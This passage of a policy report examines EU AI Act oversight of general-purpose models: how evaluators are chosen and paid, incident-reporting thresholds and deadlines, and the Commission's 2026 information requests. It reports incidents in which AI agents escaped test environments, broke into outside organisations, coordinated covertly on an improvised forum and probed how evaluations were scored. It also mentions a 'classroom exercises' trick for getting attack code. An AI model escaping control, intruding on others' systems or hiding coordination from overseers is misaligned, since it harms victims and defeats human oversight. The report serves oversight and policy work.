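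The Code adds a more independent form of testing after release. Providers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The provider normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days or retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions. These evaluators don't risk losing a fee if they report a problem. But the provider still decides who gets access, using criteria it writes and publishes, and someone else has to pay for the evaluators' time.

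### How the Commission selects evaluators

Article 4 of the procedural regulation gives the European Commission several ways to appoint independent experts for its own evaluations:

- **Open call:** The Commission publishes selection criteria and invites experts to express interest. This gives it the widest choice, but it has to wait for applications and assess them.
- **Standing list:** The Commission can keep a list of experts who answered a call and choose from it without another selection procedure. This is much faster, provided the list stays up to date.
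- **Scientific panel:** The Commission can appoint members of the panel directly, without a call.
- **Public procurement:** The Commission can invite bids under the EU's financial rules. This suits larger projects, such as a contract for an organisation to build and run a set of tests over several years.

The regulation doesn't require the Commission to rotate experts on the standing list or choose among them at random. An official who wanted a finding against Larkfield could pick the expert with the harshest record. Larkfield could object, but it would have trouble using an expert's strictness to prove that a qualified expert lacked independence. Choosing at random among suitable experts would prevent officials from picking one for a desired finding and stop experts from competing for repeat work by pleasing the Commission.

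### The scientific panel's two roles

CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments because a panel member might have to check whether their own warning about a model was right. It wanted the Commission to select evaluators through open public procurement and require them to be independent of the AI Board as well as the Commission.

It also pointed out that the AI Act doesn't task the panel with evaluating models. This is true of the panel as a body, but Article 92 expressly lets the Commission appoint experts "including from the scientific panel". The legal argument is therefore weak, although the concern about impartiality is reasonable.

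The main reasons to use panel members are speed and quality. The European Commission has already selected them for expertise in subjects such as capability evaluation and cyber offence. They have signed confidentiality declarations, and the public can read their declarations of interests. If attackers were already misusing Larkfield's model, waiting months for a procurement procedure would be hard to justify.

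Excluding the members who worked on an alert would solve most of the problem, but it may leave few candidates. Suppose eight of the 60 members can run a serious hacking evaluation and five of them helped prepare the alert. The Commission would have three to choose from, and fewer if any had ties to the provider. If the whole panel had voted on the alert, even those three would have taken a position on it.

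Alessandro Abate is both a panel member and the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, a post that the European Commission says covers model testing and evaluation. Panel member Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which does contract work for the AI Office, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for developers. None of this shows bias, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. But the Commission should probably require members to stay out of evaluations that involve their organisation's clients or tests their organisation has already run, or that follow the members' own alerts.

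### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to appoint and pay evaluators comes from audits of industrial pollution. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant hires and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial with the state regulator.

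The existing system had sensible rules on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

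The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't shop around.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
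- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in about 29% of cases. Many of their reported readings were just below the limit. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from the selection of more honest firms.

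The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think this happened because plants expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The regulator already punished serious violations, with penalties that included cutting off a plant's electricity, and without such enforcement more honest reports might have achieved little.

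The main limitation is that the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests the accuracy bonus helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts reinforce one another. For example, rechecks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business.

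### How far the result carries over to AI

The trial is a strong warning about provider-hired evaluators. Under the Code, Larkfield chooses the evaluator and can choose a different one next time, much as the Gujarat plants could. The Code also lacks Gujarat's limit on consecutive audits. But the 29% figure doesn't measure how often AI evaluators mislead anyone. Some of them publish their work and depend on a reputation for honesty, whereas the Gujarat auditors mostly sold a cheap document that nobody expected to be accurate.

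Central payment should be easy to apply to AI evaluations. Larkfield could pay a fee to the AI Office, which would choose the evaluator and pay for the tests. A €500,000 evaluation would cost 0.025% of Larkfield's €2 billion turnover. The Gujarat researchers didn't test a compulsory fee, because they raised the money for their central fund separately. The Digital Services Act already charges the largest platforms for their own supervision, but caps the charge at 0.05% of worldwide net income. A loss-making AI developer would pay nothing under such a cap, so a flat fee per model would work better.

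Random assignment is harder to apply to AI evaluators. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms did fairly standard work, so the researchers could send almost any of them to any plant. But a team that tests for biological risks can't replace one that tests hacking abilities. The AI Office could still choose at random within each speciality, but with only two qualified teams this wouldn't achieve much.

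Rechecks are the biggest difficulty. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap was good evidence of a false report. But two honest AI evaluators can get very different results because they used different prompts or tools. Results can also vary with scoring. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If the AI Office paid evaluators for matching a second team's result, they would have a reason to run the most predictable tests and avoid original ones.

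In a better recheck, the second team would use the first team's code and the same saved version of the model, and read a sample of the full transcripts. This would catch invented results and obvious scoring errors. It wouldn't show whether the first team had skipped the most important test, so an experienced evaluator would also have to review the choice of tests.

### Staff, contracts and the supply of evaluators

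If the AI Office tests models with its own staff, the evaluators don't depend on winning further contracts. In June 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's figure of 36 for the evaluation unit in August may have been counted differently.

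Lawfare reported a figure from the think tank Pour Demain of at least 160 staff by 2030, counting only the people who supervise general-purpose models. This isn't directly comparable with the office's present staff of 140, many of whom do other work. Compared with the safety unit alone, 160 would be about a fourfold increase. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter proposed 100 people for that unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole.

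If an evaluation took five people eight weeks, including preparation and the report, ten members of the safety unit working on nothing else could complete about 13 a year. The AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, some of which release several models a year. Even if no staff left, the Office would have to choose its cases carefully or pay for help.

The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute had started with £100 million, more than double the office's €46.5 million. It also reported that at least two people had moved from the office to the institute that year. The Code's drafters credited the institute's success to active headhunting, much faster hiring and pay for technical staff that was unusually high for government. MLex's *EU’s AI Office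 seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 more people, but not all of them would test models, because the hiring was partly for running a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI products under supervision.

The Commission is also buying expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender for technical help with assessing models. Its six lots average about €1.5 million each, and five of them cover particular risks:

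- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

A group led by FAR.AI won the CBRN lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it will supply the AI Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. The group also includes SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio (2026), which will develop tests for biological threats. Technopolis Group, which helped the AI Office prepare the Code, will work on sociotechnical risks. The office's own testing will therefore depend partly on tools that outsiders designed.

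Even the better-funded UK institute buys outside evaluations. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's procurement site, lists a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for such evaluations over about five months.

More money won't produce experienced evaluators quickly, and governments compete with one another for the few available. SecureBio, for example, had already won a similar contract from the US government. Providers also need these evaluators for the tests the Code requires. If the Commission hires the best biosecurity testers, Larkfield can more easily claim that it couldn't find an evaluator. If Larkfield hires them first, the Commission has to consider that contract before using them to check Larkfield's model. Training new evaluators, perhaps through paid placements with experienced teams, would help under any of the four arrangements.

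### Private auditors and licensed verifiers

Governments could also license private bodies to do the checking. Under EU product law, manufacturers of many goods already choose and pay a "notified body", approved by national authorities, to check their products. The AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed something similar for AI. In its original form, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The bill did not become law in 2025. California enacted SB 53 that year, but it doesn't require developers to get a certificate.

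In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who is on the EU's scientific panel, and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which outside auditors would use non-public information to check a company's claims about safety and security. They described four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The audits would examine the company's practices as well as the model, so they could reveal poor security or risky internal use that model tests would miss. The proposal has no legal force, and the higher levels need access that companies rarely give.

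Licensed private verifiers can pay market salaries and grow faster than a public agency, and the authority can withdraw a verifier's licence if its work is poor. But developers want certificates, so verifiers may compete by making them easy to get. Giving certified developers legal protection would strengthen this incentive, because a certificate that helps a developer in court is worth more.

Suppose a verifier could gain €2 million in extra business by being lenient, and would lose €10 million if the authority caught it and withdrew its licence. If it cared only about money, it would be lenient unless the chance of getting caught was above 20%. An authority that rechecked 20% of certificates, as in Gujarat, and spotted half of the bad ones it rechecked would catch only 10% of all bad certificates. It would have to recheck more than 40% of certificates to make leniency unprofitable.

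It would probably be cheaper to take the choice of verifier away from the developer. The authority could assign the verifier, collect the fee and receive the report at the same time as the developer. If developers keep the choice, they should at least have to tell the authority when they dismiss a verifier and why, as EU law already requires when a company dismisses its financial auditor.

The shortage of evaluators is also a problem for licensing. If only two bodies can certify models for biological risks, an authority that withdraws one body's licence leaves every developer dependent on the other. Both bodies would know this, so the threat of withdrawal wouldn't be very credible. Licensing should work better once there are enough evaluators that developers could manage without any one of them.

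## Which incidents firms must report, and how quickly

The Commission can only send evaluators to investigate a problem it knows about, and the company that runs the model often finds out first. Incident-reporting rules require the company to report it. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script*, written for the think tank CEPA, that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model broke out of a test.

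A reporting rule needs a threshold for how serious an event must be and a deadline for reporting it. Companies don't have to report events below the threshold, however tight the deadline is, and in 2026 the thresholds mattered more than the deadlines.

### How serious an event must be

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

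- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition doesn't specify how much damage counts as "serious" harm to property, so two companies could classify the same event differently. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the same problem for high-risk AI systems.

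The list does not include computer break-ins, but the Code of Practice adds them by setting a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks, theft of a model's parameters, and a model copying out its own parameters. The Commission's guidelines also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding.

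California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most types of incident count only if they cause death, bodily injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

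New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, use essentially the same definition as California.

### When the clock starts and stops

Article 55 gives no number of days. The report must come "without undue delay", and what counts as undue depends on the case. The Code of Practice gives its signatories fixed deadlines for an initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
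|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies get twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, probably because a breach can spread while the company investigates, whereas it may take a while to work out whether a model contributed to someone's death. The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days also match those in the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

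Under the Code, the time limit for reporting starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the provider can't wait for proof.

After the initial report, the provider must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the rules for high-risk systems also allow an incomplete first report. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission published a form for reports on general-purpose models in November 2025, and the form follows the list of information in the Code.

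In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

All these deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. A reporting deadline therefore works only if the company also has a duty to monitor its models.

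### One break-in under each set of rules

Suppose Larkfield has signed the Code and has trained, but not released, a new model using 2×10^26 FLOP, enough to trigger the EU's systemic-risk duties and the state laws. During a test of the model's hacking abilities, an agent leaves the test environment and enters the systems of Calder Freight, an invented haulage company in Rotterdam. The agent reads some business files but changes nothing. Larkfield's staff discover the break-in at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 April 2027, and Calder spends €40,000 checking its servers.

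| Rule | Does Larkfield have to report? | Deadline if it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | Probably, if the breach counts as serious | 10 April |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | 20 April |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | 8 April, 9 a.m. |

(The last row assumes that the 72 hours start at discovery.)

Only the Code gives Larkfield a fairly clear reason to report, and the Code is voluntary. If Larkfield had not signed it, the company could argue that it did not have to report to anyone. Yet most people would probably want an authority to know that an AI agent had escaped from a test and entered a stranger's computers.

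If the agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the port's control systems, the Code's deadline would be 7 April, but California still might not require a report unless somebody was hurt or the damage was enormous. If the agent had injured a patient by interfering with hospital equipment, and other patients were still in danger, Larkfield would have to tell the Californian authorities by 9 a.m. on 6 April.

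### The break-ins of 2026

Incidents similar to the Calder example happened several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment while the company was testing their hacking abilities, and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's agreement, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

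OpenAI disclosed the attack and published a full report on 26 August, more than a month after it happened. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that outside experts found OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communication between agents during testing in May and had let the training continue. This probably didn't trigger any reporting deadline, because nobody had yet been harmed as far as the staff knew, but a regulator would have wanted to hear about such a warning.

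According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. It also published a detailed report on its incidents. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

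In another case, OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the Australian government. It then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

### What the Commission knew

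Accounts differ on how the EU learned about the Hugging Face attack. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from "a company blog post". But a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before publishing anything. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office.

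Both accounts could be true. Benifei is a member of Parliament, and Article 55 doesn't require a company or the AI Office to tell Parliament about an incident. A notice sent "before publication" could also have arrived a few hours before. The Commission has not said when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders can't check whether it came without undue delay or within the Code's five days.

The Commission's first public response was fairly general. On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). By October the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office had judged the documents the companies supplied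 voluntarily insufficient and then sent formal information requests.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed an incident report about its agents' use of RubyGems, an online software registry, though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Independent security researchers wrote on 11 September that the agents had targeted the registry in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious claim.

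Soares describes this as a failure to submit a required report, which goes further than the evidence. The company had to report the incident only if it met the legal definition. If the researchers are wrong about the attempted attack, the incident probably didn't meet that definition.

OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum, according to Euractiv. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a training company's blog post, says instead that OpenAI's report was about this website. Euractiv's account seems more reliable because the outlet followed the story closely and spoke to the Commission. Euractiv infers from the three cases that OpenAI may read the duty narrowly and report only the worst incidents.

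*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU had been affected. If the reporting system had worked well, the Commission would already have known the answers.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Many of these incidents happened during tests, and companies may never release the models involved. The argument that such incidents fall outside the Act has three steps, which Huxiu sets out:

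1. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release.
2. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time.
3. Article 55 puts its duties on providers. A company that is only testing a model is not yet its provider, so it has nothing to report.

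The first two steps follow the Act's wording closely. The third is less certain, because other parts of the Act seem to give companies duties before release. Article 55 itself requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The duty to notify the Commission about a large model can also begin before training, which would make little sense if nobody could be a provider until release.

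The Commission takes the wider view, telling Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes models they keep in-house.

None of this settles the question, because recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its definitions, and "development" in Article 55 could also mean the past development of a model that the company later released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

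A court might choose a middle reading, under which the duties cover a model in development if the company intends to release it. This would fit the early notification rule and still exempt pure research. But a company could then avoid reporting an embarrassing incident by deciding, or claiming to have decided, never to release the model.

The objection matters less if the escaped agents also used a model already on sale, because the research exclusion applies only before a model's release. A useful incident report would therefore have to name the models involved.

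On balance, the Commission's reading seems better, because a model can damage outsiders' computers before release as well as after, and the Act's aim is to reduce large-scale risks. But a provider would have a serious argument against it in court, and EU legislators could remove the doubt with one sentence.

### Whether a break-in is a "serious incident"

Even if the Act covers the model, firms must report an incident only if it caused one of the listed harms. Fischer and Presta write that the definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property.

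They link this point to a Lawfare article by Herbosch and Bastians (2026). But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable, and that future incidents may not be.

This apparent inconsistency arises because the definition depends on results. The attackers compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. If repairs were expensive or the platform lost a lot of business, a lawyer could reasonably call this serious harm to property. If the agents had reached personal data, the company might also have breached data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. Fischer and Presta say, however, that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. The words "directly or indirectly" also let the AI Office count damage that followed from the break-in.

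Suppose equally capable agents escape in the same way, enter another company's systems and leave without breaking anything. The failure of control is just as bad, but the incident may meet none of the conditions for reporting. This is roughly Calder's position. Larkfield could argue, probably correctly, that €40,000 of checks is not serious harm to property. Whether the AI Office hears about an escape therefore depends partly on what damage the agents happen to do.

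The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, should cover more of these cases because it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If a signatory missed the Code's deadline for an incident outside the Act's definition, the Commission would have to rely on its own non-binding guidelines to show that the company was required to report it.

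The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents both took place during the grace period, so the Commission could fine a company for not reporting such an incident only if the failure counts as a continuing breach. If the company was required to report the incident, the breach probably continues until it files a report.

It is also unclear how far the duty covers harm outside the EU. The definition of a serious incident has no geographical limit, but the Act mainly addresses risks at EU level, and the Commission has specifically asked where the EU was affected. After a breach like the one in Australia, a company might reasonably think it had to report to Australian authorities but not to EU authorities, even though the same weakness could let an agent into a European health agency a week later.

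### California's higher threshold

There was less legal doubt in California, but the result was even less useful. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far has clearly met that threshold.

SB 53's clause on deceptive models came closest to covering the attack. Agents that coordinate on an unauthorised message board could be avoiding their developer's controls, and a test of hacking ability isn't designed to provoke that. But the state would also have to show deception aimed at the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois will give companies less time to report than California does, but their definitions of a reportable incident are essentially the same, so they probably wouldn't have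 required a report of the attack either.

California later sued OpenAI over the attack, although the state's AI law didn't require a report.

### Setting the threshold and the deadline

A low reporting threshold lets an authority see patterns that no single company can see. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers only high-risk systems, describes incident reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. Reports could help with general-purpose models in the same way. If OpenAI had promptly reported the May 2026 incident, the AI Office could have asked other developers to check their test environments before July. Nobody can know whether this would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the precaution would have taken little effort.

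Without mandatory reports, authorities depend on others to notice incidents. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, AI companies' own disclosures, companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, because a victim may not know whose agent broke in.

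A short deadline mainly benefits victims, who can't change passwords or check their records until they know about the break-in. The Australian government lost a month in this way. (A report to a regulator helps only if the regulator or the company then tells the victim.)

A low reporting threshold can also overwhelm an authority with trivial reports. Suppose 15 providers each report 20 near misses a month, and an official spends half a day on each report. The reviews would take 150 working days a month. That would occupy seven to eight full-time staff in an AI safety unit of just over 40 people. Some of those staff would otherwise be testing models.

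Early reports are also less reliable. A report written within three days will often name the wrong cause or miss some victims. OpenAI needed more than a month to publish its full account of the Hugging Face attack, and months after the RubyGems incident it still could not confirm the researchers' main claim.

Companies may also fear that a frank report will be used against them. Hennis quotes the Code of Practice's assurance that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission says the same about its reporting form. This protection is fairly limited, because the facts in a report can still help the Commission build a case for a fine. A company's lawyers will therefore tend to argue that a borderline incident falls below the reporting threshold.

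Requiring a quick first report and a fuller one later would remove most of the conflict between speed and accuracy. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. The Code already separates initial and final reports, so the AI rules only need to put a similar structure into binding law.

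Whether a firm must report an incident should also depend on what the model did. A sensible rule would require a short notice within 72 hours whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, even if the model causes no damage and has not been released. Larkfield could write such a notice about Calder in an hour. The notice would name the model, the victim and the steps taken so far, and Larkfield could explain the causes later.

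Near misses need a different approach because they are far more common and few are urgent. The Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they reassess risks, but not to report each one. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. The AI Office could see most of the patterns from a quarterly summary by each provider, which would take a small fraction of the work of individual reports. A model escape that the company stopped at the last moment could still justify an immediate notice.

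GovAI also suggests testing a "safe harbour" that would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. US aviation has used a similar arrangement for decades. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and safety officials get information they would otherwise never see.

The comparison with aviation has limits, because a pilot who reports a mistake was usually in danger too, while an AI company may profit from the shortcuts that led to an incident. Full immunity would let a company test carelessly and escape punishment by reporting the incident. Legal protection for companies that report should probably cover honest errors in the first notice and reduce the fine for a breach the company reports promptly. It should not cover the careless testing itself, or a company that stays silent until outside researchers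 publish details of the incident.

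## Information requests, confidentiality and disclosure

A company writes its own incident report and decides what to put in it. If the AI Office wants to know more, it can send a request for information. It first did so on 24 August 2026.

### What the first requests asked

The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described their contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, so nearly every recipient probably got those questions. The developers of the "most advanced" models also had to explain:

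- how they protect their models and the buildings and computers that house them, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety advice from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

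Some companies got more questions because they have more duties, and Mätzler says the additional questions were about the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. Other providers got no request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The possibility of avoiding a request gives companies a reason to cooperate early. But outsiders can't tell whether a company that received no request had satisfied the AI Office or the office had not yet got to it.

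Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. This suggests that many companies neglected these duties during the grace period, when nobody could fine them. It doesn't prove a breach in any single case, since providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and a second set of questions

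The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its information requests. In October, Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Two days later, a Euronews report of an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic made the requests sound new.

The October reports were probably mostly about the August requests. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", the same three topics she had described in August.

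However, the Commission later asked both companies specifically about the incidents. Uuk reports that in November it asked how they had changed their risk assessment and security practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates a request about the break-ins to October. That could be the same request or a separate one, so the Commission has questioned the two companies at least twice.

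The answer to one of the later questions, where the EU was affected, could decide whether the Commission has a case. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, doubts that the Act covers even such escapes.

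Both companies have answered, but their replies are not public. In early December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was "currently assessing" them, and Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The process has been fairly slow. According to a news report carried by Euronext, officials were already considering a more formal follow-up just before the enforcement powers began.

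The replies are also only the companies' own accounts. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers tell it, including their computing use and test results. They are right that relying on these accounts is a weakness, because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer only if it finds out that the answer was misleading.

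### Whether a company can ignore a "simple request"

According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". The term comes from EU competition law, where the Commission can ask for information in two ways. A company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading answer. If the Commission demands the information by a formal decision, the company must answer, and the Commission can also fine it for not answering.

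The AI Act doesn't make this distinction. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. Read literally, the Act lets the Commission fine a company that ignores a simple request. Agence Europe quoted Virkkunen as saying that answers would become mandatory in August 2026.

The Commission seems likely to give a second chance to a company that doesn't answer a request for information. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a new request and then fine the company if it still doesn't answer. This is safer for the Commission because Article 91 requires requests to mention fines only for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company fined for ignoring the first request could argue that it was never warned about fines for not answering. A second request that included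 this warning would remove that argument and delay the Commission by only a few weeks.

A company would be unwise to ignore a simple request. If Larkfield, the invented company in earlier sections, did so, it would gain little time and would give the AI Office a good reason to look at it more closely.

### Confidentiality and experts' security

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

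The independent experts who test models for the European Commission may see the most sensitive material. Under the procedural regulation, the Commission must assess whether an expert has or can use suitable security protocols before it appoints that expert. Experts must keep these protocols in place throughout the appointment and keep what they learn confidential.

CCIA Europe complained that the draft only required the Commission to "take into account" whether an expert had security protocols, and wanted to make them mandatory. The Commission added "and assess", so it must now examine an expert's protocols, but the regulation still doesn't explicitly stop it from appointing an expert whose security is poor. CCIA Europe also wanted experts to delete the data they hold when their contract ends. The final text largely meets this request by applying Article 78's rules on security and deletion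 to experts, but it doesn't require the Commission to check that they have deleted the data.

The Commission may also receive some information continuously, such as live data on attempted misuse that a provider sends through an API. The regulation lets the Commission decide how this works and for how long. CCIA Europe worried that providers would have no chance to suggest a more secure method. The Commission responded with a provision that it "may" invite the provider to propose one. The invitation should have been mandatory, since the provider usually knows the weak points of its own systems and asking takes little time.

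### Who can read the Commission's file

A company that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence, but the Commission's file may contain other companies' secrets. Suppose the Commission accuses Larkfield of negligence for not testing whether its model would write attack code for "classroom exercises". The Commission relies on internal test reports from Fenwright, an invented competitor, to show that the industry already knew about the trick. Larkfield needs those reports to defend itself, but Fenwright doesn't want its rival to read them.

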